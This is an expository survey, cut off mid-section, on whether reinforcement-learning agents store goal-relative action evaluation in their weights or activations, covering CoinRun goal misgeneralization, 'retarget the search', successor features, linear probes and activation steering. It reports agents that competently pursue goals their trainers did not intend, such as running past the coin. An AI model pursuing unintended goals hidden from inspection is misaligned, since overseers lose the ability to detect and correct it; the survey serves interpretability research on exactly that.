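# Locating goal-conditioned action evaluation in the parameters of neural networks

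## Goals, action scores, weights and activations

An artificial neural network that controls a game character or a robot repeatedly takes in an observation and picks an action. Reinforcement learning trains such a network by trial and error, strengthening whatever led to reward. The trained network, called an agent, tends to behave as though it had a goal, such as gathering coal or reaching the end of a level. Goal-conditioned action evaluation is a computation that rates each available action by how well it would serve a particular goal. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, want to know where in an agent this rating comes from. The agent may represent its current goal in the data it computes while running, or training may have built the preference into the network's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, so that the goal never appears in that data.

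### Weights and activations

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and the current input. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) writes this out for a simple network that maps a state s, given as a list of numbers, to one output per action. With three layers, the computation runs:

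$$h_1 = \text{relu}(W_1 s + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad N(s) = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

The matrices $W_i$ and the vectors $b_i$ are the weights. The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of each $h_i$ (the neurons) and the outputs $N(s)$ are activations, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. Usually gradient descent finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in a direction that lowers the training loss or raises the expected reward. In the paper's own method, a language model writes the weights directly. For a given network layout, the weights completely determine how the network will act.

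Suppose an agent can mine or drink. It has two inputs: c is 1 if coal is next to it and 0 otherwise, and w is the same for water. It scores mining as 2c and drinking as w, and takes the action with the higher score. When both coal and water are next to it, the scores are 2 and 1, so it mines. Its preference for coal is stored in the 2, which is a weight. The activations represent that coal is present, but none of them represents coal as the goal, so someone would have to change a weight to make the agent drink in this case.

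Now suppose the agent has a third input, g, which is 1 when the goal is coal and 0 when it is water. The score for mining is relu(c + g − 1) and the score for drinking is relu(w − g). With both coal and water in reach, these scores are 1 and 0 when g = 1, and 0 and 1 when g = 0, with the same weights in both cases. We call g a goal variable, which is an activation that marks the goal the agent is pursuing and that later computation uses. Retargeting means making a trained agent pursue a different goal by changing its internals directly. This second agent can be retargeted by overwriting one activation, g.

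Some designers deliberately give the network a goal variable. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) studies agents that receive a goal G along with the state S and choose actions from a distribution P(A | S, G). An encoder compresses the goal into a code and passes it to the part of the network that picks actions, and the two are trained together. The paper shows that if that part is flexible enough, training it to predict the right actions also forces the code to keep all the information about the goal needed to choose an action. A code trained to predict values instead may lose some of that information. The harder cases are agents that never receive a goal as input. If they have goals, training must have put them somewhere in the network.

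### Scores, returns and values

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into action probabilities. The scores at the output of a policy network are its logits. Many agents sample an action instead of always taking the top one, with probabilities given by the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of action a. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 73 and 27 percent. So do logits of 102 and 101, because only the differences count. This is one reason to be careful with the word "evaluation". A logit ranks an action against its rivals at that moment, and nothing in the formula makes it an estimate of how things will turn out.

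An estimate of that kind needs a few more definitions. The reward r is the number the environment hands the agent after each step. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The goal-conditioned action value Q(s, a, g) is the same quantity with the rewards that goal g would hand out in place of the environment's own.

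Suppose g is "get coal", with a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent can reach the coal in three steps. A step towards the coal has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. A step away adds two moves, so its value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For the goal "get water", the same two steps might rank in the opposite order. Action values differ from reflexes because they depend on what happens after the action. A reflex is a learned link from a situation to an action that does not depend on predicted consequences. An agent with the reflex "if coal is to the left, go left" would often make the same move as an agent that computed and compared the two values.

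Much of the work on goals inside networks uses actor-critic agents, which have two outputs. The actor produces the logits, and the critic produces a single number, V(s), which estimates the return from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate. The actor and critic may share most of their layers or none. The small agent in *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024), for instance, has a four-layer actor and an entirely separate three-layer critic. V(s) rates states rather than individual actions, and the trained agent can act without computing it, so the critic is a poor candidate for where the agent evaluates actions.

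### A high reward leaves the goal open

We can't tell from the reward used in training what an agent ends up evaluating. The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. In ordinary training levels the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent this way and then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level, missing the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had been perfectly correlated during training, and the second was apparently easier to learn. The critic's value estimate also rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than as it approached the coin.

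Success rates don't always show whether an agent has learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small gap could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from having learned to seek coins. In one test level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever at the right-hand side with the coin behind it.

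More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. This result rules out one wrong goal but doesn't identify the right one or show how the network computes it. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) generalize the problem by defining a "training-compatible goal set", the set of all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received. Training narrows the candidates only to that set. Even this assumes that the agent learned a goal, when a set of habits such as running right and jumping over obstacles might have earned the same reward.

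Better predictions of behaviour do not show how a network represents goals either. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model with a handful of hidden variables to forecast which goals an agent will prefer after several stages of training. The forecasts are useful though imperfect, and they assume that the value of a goal is a weighted sum over its features. But the hidden variables belong to the researchers' model of the agent, and finding out whether the network contains anything that corresponds to them requires examining its internals.

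### What "in the weights" can mean

The claim that an agent stores its evaluation in the weights means that no variable marks which goal the agent is pursuing while it runs, and that the parameters themselves fix its preference for actions that serve one goal over actions that serve another. It cannot mean that the scores themselves are in the weights, because every score a network uses when it acts is an activation, as in both toy agents above. It also has to mean more than that weights are involved, because weights help produce every activation, including a goal variable.

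This distinction can blur in real agents. An agent that leaves its coal and walks to the lake when it gets thirsty seems to have switched goals, but fixed weights acting on the thirst reading could produce the same behaviour. A neuron that the vectors $b_i$ hold at a constant value is also hard to classify. Training would have fixed that value, as it does a weight, but later layers would take it as input just as they do g, and an experimenter could overwrite it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* gives a concrete example, a gridworld agent trained in short alternating phases to pick up blue keys or purple keys. By the end of most phases, it scored around 0.9 or better out of a possible 1 on the current colour. The observation didn't indicate which colour was being rewarded, so any difference between a blue-seeking snapshot and a purple-seeking one must lie in their weights.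 The paper's guess is that the network has a modular goal representation that training flips back and forth. That may be right, but quickly relearning a few reflexes would produce much the same behaviour.

### Retargeting the search

Interest in this question goes back to a proposal about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) suggested that with good enough interpretability tools, one could skip elaborate training schemes and "just retarget the search". He assumed a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which a capable AI ends up with an internal concept that corresponds to a suitable target, such as what the user intends. He also assumed that the AI develops a general-purpose internal search process that can take in many different objectives and return plans for them.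 If both assumptions hold, one could find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's objective.

The proposal appealed to Wentworth because he thought setting the objective by hand would remove the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system pursues something other than the objective its trainers chose. It does not settle which objective to choose, and he did not think the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He was open to either rewiring the search or setting its input state, which here means changing weights or changing activations. The proposal requires the search and its target to be separable, whether the target is stored in weights or activations.

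In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah doubted that neural networks would rely mainly on search. He argued that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, and that a model with 10^15 operations to spend can't evaluate 10^100 plans. It might well compare ten plans, or a million, but its choice would then depend mostly on how it generated those plans, which a new target at the comparison stage wouldn't change. Wentworth answered that good rules of thumb are often general too. For example, straight-line distance, which ignores a maze's walls, can guide the search for a path between any two points in the maze.

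Shah then asked which architecture they were discussing. If the whole agent is one big search with a fixed objective, he saw no reason for gradient descent to keep that search general when it could embed "a bunch of goal-specific heuristics" to make it faster. Wentworth meant a search routine that the agent calls repeatedly on subproblems, and which must therefore accept new targets. Retargeting the agent would change only the outermost call. He cited humans as evidence. Within a couple of years, a colleague of his had found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, so he inferred that something in the human mind accepts new targets. Shah granted that a learned program could be built this way, but still expected trained systems to be much more tuned to their domains, with search playing a minor role.

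Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* brought up Stockfish, the chess program. Its search could work toward a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible. But much of its strength comes from specialised judgements about which moves tend to win and from tables of solved endgames, which would be useless for that objective. Someone would have to build replacements more or less from scratch. The usual reply in the thread was that the systems worth worrying about are general ones, which cannot rely so heavily on methods specific to one task. That reply concerns future systems. A network trained on a single reward might still resemble Stockfish, with its goal spread through its task-specific shortcuts and no single place to write in a new one.

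The discussion has not settled since. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) points out that a network has a limited number of steps in which to compute an action, so it can only approximate an open-ended search, and would do so with a series of heuristics. It adds that many forms of search do not imply an overarching goal. It recommends looking for smaller pieces, such as generating options, eliminating them, or evaluating them by assigning scores. Wentworth has kept the larger aim. At the end of 2025, the last step in his *The Plan* was still to retarget the search, after developing more theory on how to read an AI's concepts. One reader replied that even with a retargetable search, it was hard to see how anyone would point it at something as indirect as what humans would value on reflection.

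### The goal-weights hypothesis

Thomas Bush tried the idea on a small scale in 2025, with an agent of about five million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. He looked for goals in the agent's activations and found nothing beyond what could be inferred from the observation. He suggested that the agent might still evaluate actions in light of goals, with the evaluation embedded in its weights. He loosely defined "goal weights" as a set of weights that implement a circuit for judging how favourable different actions are with respect to different goals. He redirected the agent by replacing a small fraction of its weights with weights from retrained copies, but he thought reflexes tied to particular goals were a likelier explanation than long-range planning.

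The hypothesis matters to anyone who has to check an AI system before relying on it. If the goal is a variable in the activations, an inspector may be able to read and overwrite it while the system runs. If the goal is fixed in the weights, a search through the activations can find no goal even when the system consistently pursues one its developers didn't choose, and correcting the system requires finding the right parameters to edit.

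## Three forms a goal-relative scoring circuit could take

Bush's definition of goal weights requires a circuit that evaluates actions relative to different goals, but doesn't specify how the circuit does so. Reinforcement learning suggests at least three designs. A shared scorer takes the goal as a number and uses it to score every action. Separate links connect situations directly to actions, with one set of links for each goal and no number representing the goal. An outcome weigher predicts each action's outcomes and multiplies those predictions by how much each outcome counts. The three designs can behave identically on familiar tasks, but they can be told apart by probing the network, editing it or giving it a new task.

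Suppose an agent in a game like Craftax sees a cow and some coal, both within reach. It can attack the cow, mine the coal or wander off. It scores each action and takes the one with the highest score.

### A shared scorer that reads the goal

Suppose the agent has a goal variable made of two activations, $g_{cow}$ and $g_{coal}$, with 1 for the goal it is pursuing and 0 for the other. With both objects in view, its scores are

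$$z_{attack} = 2\,g_{cow}, \qquad z_{mine} = 2\,g_{coal}, \qquad z_{wander} = 0.5$$

When the goal is the cow, the scores are 2, 0 and 0.5, so the agent attacks. When the goal is coal, they are 0, 2 and 0.5, so it mines.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, built a full-scale version. A value function usually covers one goal. An earlier system, Horde, handled many goals by learning a separate value function for each. Schaul and colleagues trained a single network, Q(s, a, g; θ), where θ stands for the weights, to approximate the best achievable value of every action for every goal in a set. The simplest design feeds the state and the goal in together. Another uses two subnetworks, one of which turns the state and action into a list of numbers e while the other turns the goal into a list k of the same length. A dot product then combines them:

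$$Q(s, a, g; \theta) = e(s, a) \cdot k(g)$$

To train the two-part design, known values were arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and the table was factored into a short list of numbers for each row and each column. One subnetwork then learned to produce the lists for states, and the other learned to produce the lists for goals. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values.

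A shared scorer is attractive because it may handle goals it never trained on. In a small gridworld with deadly lava blocks, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the possible goal positions and got useful behaviour on the other half. They also tried a harder split in a four-room maze, training on goals in three rooms and testing on goals in the fourth. The network scored 24 ± 8 percent, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. This result depended on the network having already seen states in the fourth room during training, though never as goals.

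In a network like this, θ determines how to score actions for any goal, and g determines which goal applies. Read literally, Bush's definition would count θ as goal weights, even though an inspector could read the current goal from the activations. The narrower claim that the goal itself is in the weights can be true only of a network without g.

### Separate links for each goal

The simplest way to get one is to put fixed weights of 2 and 0 where the shared scorer had $2g_{cow}$ and $2g_{coal}$. With both objects in view, the scores are always 2, 0 and 0.5, and the agent always attacks. More generally, let $c_i(s)$ be an activation that is 1 when situation i holds, such as "cow in reach", and 0 otherwise. Then

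$$z_a(s) = b_a + \sum_i c_i(s)\,U_{i,a}$$

where $U_{i,a}$ is the fixed strength of the link from situation i to action a, and $b_a$ is a constant, here 0.5 for wandering. An agent of this kind could still be good at getting coal. It might have one link for approaching distant coal, another for mining it and a third for making a pickaxe first. The coal "goal" would then be our name for that bundle of links, and a preference for cows over coal would be a matter of which links are stronger.

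Training can easily produce such links. Actor-critic training, described earlier, is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly. If the agent takes action a and the result beats the critic's estimate by an amount A, the link from situation i to any action b changes by

$$\Delta U_{i,b} = \eta\, A\, c_i(s)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b = a] - \pi(b \mid s)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and the bracketed 1 equals one for the action taken and zero for the others. If the agent samples its actions, scores of 2, 0 and 0.5 give mining a probability of about 10 percent. Suppose it happens to mine, A is 1 and η is 0.1. The link from coal to mining grows by 0.09. Nothing in the update requires the network to predict that mining yields coal. The reward only scales the size of the change, and the network keeps no separate record of it. The link from the cow to mining also grows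 by 0.09, simply because the cow was in view.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (Beren, 2022) uses this kind of learning to explain why an agent trained on reward need not pursue reward, a claim that had puzzled Beren. The agent may instead repeat what reward strengthened in the past, and Beren argues that policy-gradient training directly produces such cached behaviours. The claim comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 as an account of how values form in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), defines shards as influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, if a friend's smile is rewarding, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and those thoughts become part of a "friendship" shard.

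*Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, applies the idea to neural networks and treats shards as subcircuits. In its example, a baby accidentally gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The taste strengthens the computations that ran just before, including one that makes him reach for bright red disks. If crying then brings a lollipop within reach, crying becomes linked to reaching, and the chain of behaviour grows. The simplest shard in this account is a trigger that sets off a rote sequence of behaviour, which is what the toy agent has.

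Large shards, according to the overview, can also plan and bargain with each other. Someone might turn down a prestigious law school because they expect it to make them more egotistical, which would work against their other values. A shard that does this is predicting consequences rather than acting by reflex. Finding that a network is made of shards therefore wouldn't settle whether any of them evaluates actions. In the overview's account, shards may either share the circuits that detect objects or have their own. If they share them, damage to a single detector would disrupt several goals at once, even in an agent with no shared scorer. The overview presents all this as a research programme that, on priors, will probably not work out.

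In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), Bush drew on the theory to suggest that retraining his agent to gather coal might only have strengthened habits that were already useful for that task. He thought the agent had sets of weights tied to particular goals, with no common set that could be directed at any goal, which would make it an agent of separate links.

### Predicted outcomes and a weighing vector

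Now suppose the agent predicts two outcomes for each action, getting a cow and getting coal. It weights each prediction by the importance of that outcome and adds up the results. The predictions in this table are invented, like the rest of the example. The importance of cows and then of coal is listed in w.

| Action | Predicted outcomes (cow, coal) | Score when w = (1, 0.2) | Score when w = (0.2, 1) |
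|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Mine | (0, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Wander | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Changing two numbers makes an agent that hunts cows mine coal instead. The same change would also alter the agent's behavior in every other situation where it predicts cows or coal, including situations nobody had considered.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general version. They start by writing the expected reward for a step as φ · w, where φ lists the events that may matter in that step, such as killing a cow or picking up coal. This is less restrictive than it looks, since the reward itself could be one of the listed events. Under a fixed policy π, the value of an action is then

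$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\phi_{t+1}\cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2}\cdot w + \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2} + \dots\big]\cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

where the expectation is over what happens after the agent takes action a in state s. The vector w comes out of the expectation because it is the same at every step. What remains, ψ, is the list of successor features. Each entry is the discounted amount of one kind of event that the agent can expect if it takes the action and follows π afterwards. The entries obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values:

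$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big]$$

So any method that can learn values can learn ψ, with events in place of rewards.

The product ψ · w has the same form as the e · k of the two-part universal value function, and Barreto and colleagues note the connection. But the entries of e can take any values that make the dot product correct, whereas each entry of ψ is a prediction that an experimenter can check. If the cow entry for attacking is 0.9 and attacking rarely yields a cow, either the agent has predicted badly or the experimenter has misread the entry.

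The importances in w can be activations or weights. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the tastes of an animal that prefers water when thirsty and food when hungry, and point out that w could be a direct function of the agent's observations. In that case w is a goal variable. It could also be a pair of constants in the last layer, the same for every input. The network would then still evaluate consequences, but its goal would not appear anywhere in the activations. This is the most interesting version of the goal-weights hypothesis, because a few weights would fix the goal for everything the agent does.

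There is some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce it. Suppose the network computes its predictions for action a as $\psi(s,a) = M_a h(s)$, where h(s) is a hidden layer and $M_a$ a matrix of weights. Then

$$w \cdot M_a h(s) = (M_a^{\top} w) \cdot h(s)$$

and the network could store the combined vector $M_a^{\top} w$ for each action without ever computing an outcome. With only one reward in training, the combined version scores just as well and needs fewer weights. The 0.9, 0.16 and 0.36 in the table would become direct links from the situation to the actions. An agent whose rewards vary during training has more to gain from keeping the predictions and importances apart, because otherwise it has to relearn every combined vector when the reward changes.

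#### How far new weights can redirect old predictions

Changing w does not automatically produce the best behaviour for the new goal. The predictions in ψ assume that the agent follows its old policy after the first action, and that policy may suit the new goal badly. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who has learned one policy for getting the best coffee in a new city and another for getting the best food. Each policy takes her straight to the relevant place. Today she wants both equally, and a café in between would suit her better than either place, but she would have to explore a little to find it. If she follows the coffee policy after exploring, she reaches the same coffee shop slightly later, so exploring scores lower than going straight there, however she sets w. The food policy has the same problem,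 so she never finds the café.

The usual remedy is to learn ψ for several policies and let the agent take whichever action looks best under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement and prove that, with exact predictions, the result is at least as good as every policy in the collection. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best policy for a new w:

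$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here the $w_j$ are the goals the agent has already learned, $\phi_{max}$ is the largest size φ can have, and ε is the error in the predicted values. The guarantee is useful mainly for goals close to the learned ones. The two settings of w in the cow-and-coal table are about 1.13 apart, so with γ = 0.9 and no prediction error the bound is 22.6 $\phi_{max}$. No policy could lose more than about 20.4 $\phi_{max}$ at either setting, so the theorem guarantees nothing about switching between them.

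In practice, the method often does much better than its guarantee. Barreto and colleagues trained an agent on 250 successive navigation tasks, each with different rewards for three classes of object. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others it had not trained on. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exactly a weighted sum of the features.

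Borsa and colleagues compared several designs in a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agents trained on four goals, each to collect one kind of object, and were tested on new combinations of these goals, some with negative weights for objects to avoid. All the designs, including plain universal value functions, did well without further learning, but those that used successor features did considerably better. Choosing among the policies for the four trained goals generally worked better than using the network's extrapolated policy for the new goal. That gap nearly closed when training covered a wider range of extrapolated policies. How well an agent handles a new goal therefore depends on its training as well as its design, so poor generalisation alone would not rule out a shared scorer.

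### What each form predicts

The designs should produce different results on four tests that researchers can run on a trained agent. One is a goal probe, which is trained to predict the current goal from the activations. It should succeed with a shared scorer, and also with an outcome weigher that receives w as an input. Its accuracy needs to be compared with that of a second probe given only the scene, because the scene often reveals the likely goal. If an agent with separate links always attacks when a cow is in reach, for example, a probe would appear to find the cow goal when it was actually detecting the cow or the coming attack. If w is a pair of fixed weights, there is no changing goal for a probe to find, though probes might still recover the predicted outcomes of each action.

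In an activation swap, the experimenter records some activations while the agent is doing one thing and inserts them while it is doing another. Swapping the shared scorer's goal variable changes the scores for attacking, mining and wandering from 2, 0 and 0.5 to 0, 2 and 0.5, so the agent mines. The separate-links agent has no goal variable to swap. Overwriting its "cow in reach" activation with 0 would change the scores to 0, 0 and 0.5, so the agent would wander off instead of mining.

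Suppose an outcome weigher has w fixed at (1, 0.2), and the experimenter swaps its predictions for attacking and mining. Mining now scores 0.9, so the agent mines, but only because its activations encode the prediction that mining will yield a cow. The swap changes the agent's predictions but not its preferences.

Small weight edits can redirect all of these agents, so redirection alone doesn't show which kind of circuit an agent has. Raising the separate-links agent's coal-to-mining link from 0 to 3 makes it mine coal when both objects are in reach, but doesn't affect whether it crosses a field to get to coal or makes a pickaxe. Each of those behaviors needs its own edit. In the outcome weigher with fixed w, changing two numbers should affect all three behaviors together. Weight-editing experiments are therefore most informative when they test the edited agent in situations that weren't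 used to choose the edit.

Finally, suppose the agent is given a new goal that it was never trained on, to avoid both cows and coal. With w = (−1, −1), the outcome weigher scores attacking at −0.9, mining at −0.8 and wandering at −0.6, so it wanders. The toy shared scorer would do the same with both goal activations at −1, but only because its formula is so simple. A real network might not generalize as well to inputs outside its training. The separate-links agent has no way to receive the new goal. If the new goal is to find water, even the outcome weigher can't score actions for it, because neither of its predictions concerns water.

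| Design | Goal probe | Activation swap | Small weight edit | Untrained goal or combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scorer | Finds the goal, beyond what the scene gives away | Swapping g re-ranks the actions | Redirects the agent generally if it changes g; may affect every goal if it changes the scorer | Often works near trained goals, less reliably far from them |
| Separate links | Finds situations and coming actions, but no separate goal | Can trigger or block a habit, but can't supply a missing one | Changes particular habits | No links for a new goal; in a combination, the strongest link wins |
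| Outcome weigher, w as input | Finds w and the predicted outcomes | Swapping w re-ranks the actions | Redirects the agent generally if it changes how the network sets w | Works for new mixtures of predicted outcomes if the old policies suit them |
| Outcome weigher, w fixed | Finds predicted outcomes, but no goal | Swapping predictions changes the choice but not the preference | A few numbers redirect the agent generally | As above, once someone has edited w |

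These are predictions about clean designs, and a trained network may mix them. It could have a goal variable that only switches bundles of reflexes on and off. The toy shared scorer may do no more than this, since nothing in its formula makes the 2 a forecast. Transformers that find paths through graphs can mix the designs in another way, by reading a target from the input and looking up a score for each next step in a table stored in their weights. A positive goal probe therefore shows where the network represents the goal, but not whether its scores reflect the consequences of actions.

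### Telling an evaluation from a policy

When the cow matters more, all of the toy agents rank the actions in the same order: attack, wander, mine. An observer who saw only their actions in this scene could not tell them apart. Asking whether an agent acts as if it were maximising something doesn't help much either. Borsa and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function, and that one is easy to find. For example, the reward can be 0 whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The separate-links agent is then a perfect maximiser, and so is an agent that walks in circles. Calling an agent's scores "values" for this reward adds nothing to a description of what it does.

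More data about behaviour doesn't remove the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a reward function is inferred from sources such as expert demonstrations, several candidates often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. The same goes for scores inside the agent. Only the differences between scores affect behaviour, so adding the same constant to every action's score in a scene changes nothing, and the constant can vary from scene to scene. If the agent always takes the top-scoring action, even more changes are possible, since any change that preserves the order of the scores preserves its behaviour.

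Good behaviour doesn't require accurate values. When Schaul and colleagues compressed their table of values into a short list of numbers for each state and goal, a few numbers per list were enough for optimal behaviour. Longer lists made the values more accurate but didn't improve the policy. A researcher therefore can't infer from competent behaviour that an agent's values are accurate, and can't rule out that a competent agent uses values just because its estimates are poor.

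The word "evaluation" should also cover networks that don't compare possible futures while they run. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimisers, which search for the best option at run time, from amortised ones, which apply a fixed function they learned earlier, and suggests treating these as the ends of a spectrum. A universal value function is amortised because it stores the results of past learning, but it would be strange to deny that a network trained to estimate returns evaluates actions. Run-time search would be good evidence of evaluation, but requiring it would exclude the clearest examples.

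A more useful standard is whether describing a circuit as an evaluation correctly predicts the network's behavior in conditions that a list of reflexes would not cover. One such test is whether the circuit is reused across goals. If it scores actions for both cows and coal, disabling part of it should distort choices about both. Researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as damage to the agent's ability to see objects, for instance by checking whether probes can still find the cow and the coal afterwards. Reuse isn't necessary for evaluation, since an agent with one goal may still evaluate actions, but without it there is little reason to describe the circuit as scoring actions relative to different goals.

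Evaluations should also respond to changed consequences. If the chance of getting the cow falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the outcome weigher's score for attacking falls to 0.3, below the 0.36 for wandering, and the agent should give up on the cow. The score from a bare cow-to-attack link stays at 2. This test is fair only if the agent can observe the change, since a value learned earlier can't reflect a change the agent can't detect. The tests should also include new situations. Suppose the agent has met fences around sheep and has met cows in the open, but has never seen a fenced cow. An agent that predicts outcomes should score attacking lower because the fence is in the way. An agent with a general habit of ignoring fenced animals would also pass, so experimenters would need several kinds of obstacle, and the scores should fall further for obstacles that make success less likely. A large collection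 of reflexes could produce any one of these results, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the number of untrained cases grows.

An agent's preference for a goal is distinct from its skill at reaching it. The CoinRun agent described earlier kept its skill at jumping and dodging while heading for the wrong place. When researchers edit weights, they can easily mistake a change in one for a change in the other. An agent may collect more coal after an edit because it now prefers coal, or because it has become better at mining. To separate these, researchers can first find scenes where the original agent already mines competently, for instance because coal is the only thing around. If only the preference has changed, performance there should stay about the same, and the change should show up mainly when coal competes with something else. The agent should also still be able to kill a cow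 that blocks its way to the coal. Barreto's design builds in this separation by storing preferences in w and knowledge of what actions lead to in ψ. If the rewards change, only w has to be relearned for the old predictions to be scored correctly, and if cows become harder to catch, only ψ does. Ordinary training doesn't impose this division, so in most agents researchers would have to establish it by experiment.

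## Searching the activations for goals and action values

Researchers who argue that an agent's goal is stored in its weights usually begin by looking for the goal in its activations. When they don't find it there, they infer that training put it somewhere else. The strength of that inference depends on how good the search was and how well the same tools perform on other networks.

### Probes, baselines and steering

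To look for a goal, a researcher runs the agent through many episodes and saves the activations h of one layer at every step, together with a label, such as the item the agent went on to collect. The researcher then fits a linear probe, which gives each possible label k a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

and predicts the label with the highest score. Fitting changes only the probe's own numbers, $w_k$ and $b_k$, while the agent's weights stay as they were. The probe's accuracy on fresh episodes measures how well a weighted sum of activations can predict the label.

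The likely goal can often be guessed from the scene, so the researcher compares this accuracy with that of a baseline probe that takes the raw observation as input instead of h. If the probe on h does better, the network has either combined parts of the observation in a useful way or kept information from earlier, such as a decision to go for coal.

Steering tests whether the network uses what the probe found. While the agent runs, the researcher replaces h with

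$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where d is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. If d is the probe's vector for coal, the probe's coal score must rise, by $\alpha \lVert w_{coal} \rVert^2$, but the agent's behaviour need not change. If the agent heads for coal, later layers respond to that direction. If it carries on as before, they may not use the information at all, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer, strength or direction.

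### The null result in Craftax

Bush's agent was a reasonable place to look for a goal variable because it is a transformer that works from a buffer of past observations, so it could in principle select a goal and retain it. There was also reason to think such a search could succeed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that some channels in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban hold the directions in which boxes will move.

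Bush fitted linear probes for four things the agent might be aiming at: the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation. When he steered the agent with the probes' vectors, it did not switch to other goals.

The two sets of probes could tie in accuracy even if the network has a goal variable. Suppose the agent switches on an activation $g_{cow}$ whenever a cow is in view, and later layers use $g_{cow}$ to score actions. A probe on the activations would find it, but a baseline probe could do equally well by detecting cows in the observation. So the comparison can only detect goals that can't be inferred from the current observation. The tie is evidence against goals of that kind, because if the agent had been carrying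 an earlier decision in a linear form, and that decision affected what it did next, the activation probes should have been more accurate.

Bush's labels also cover only the next event. If an agent seeking iron has to gather wood first, the label would be "wood" while the goal variable stood for iron. Linear probes can also miss a goal that the network encodes nonlinearly. Suppose the goal is coal when exactly one of two neurons is on, and water when both or neither are. No weighted sum of the two neurons separates these cases, but a later layer with two relu neurons could. None of this is evidence that the Craftax agent has a hidden goal variable, but a null result for four linear targets does little to rule one out.

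The failed steering could be stronger evidence, because it would count against even a goal variable that merely changed with the scene. That depends on whether a probe's vector is a good direction in which to steer the activations.

### The maze agent's cheese channels

Two years earlier, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had redirected an agent by changing one activation. The agent is a network of 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Very rarely, as *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* notes, it gets stuck somewhere unexpected. Using three distances, including the distance from the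 cheese to the corner, Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

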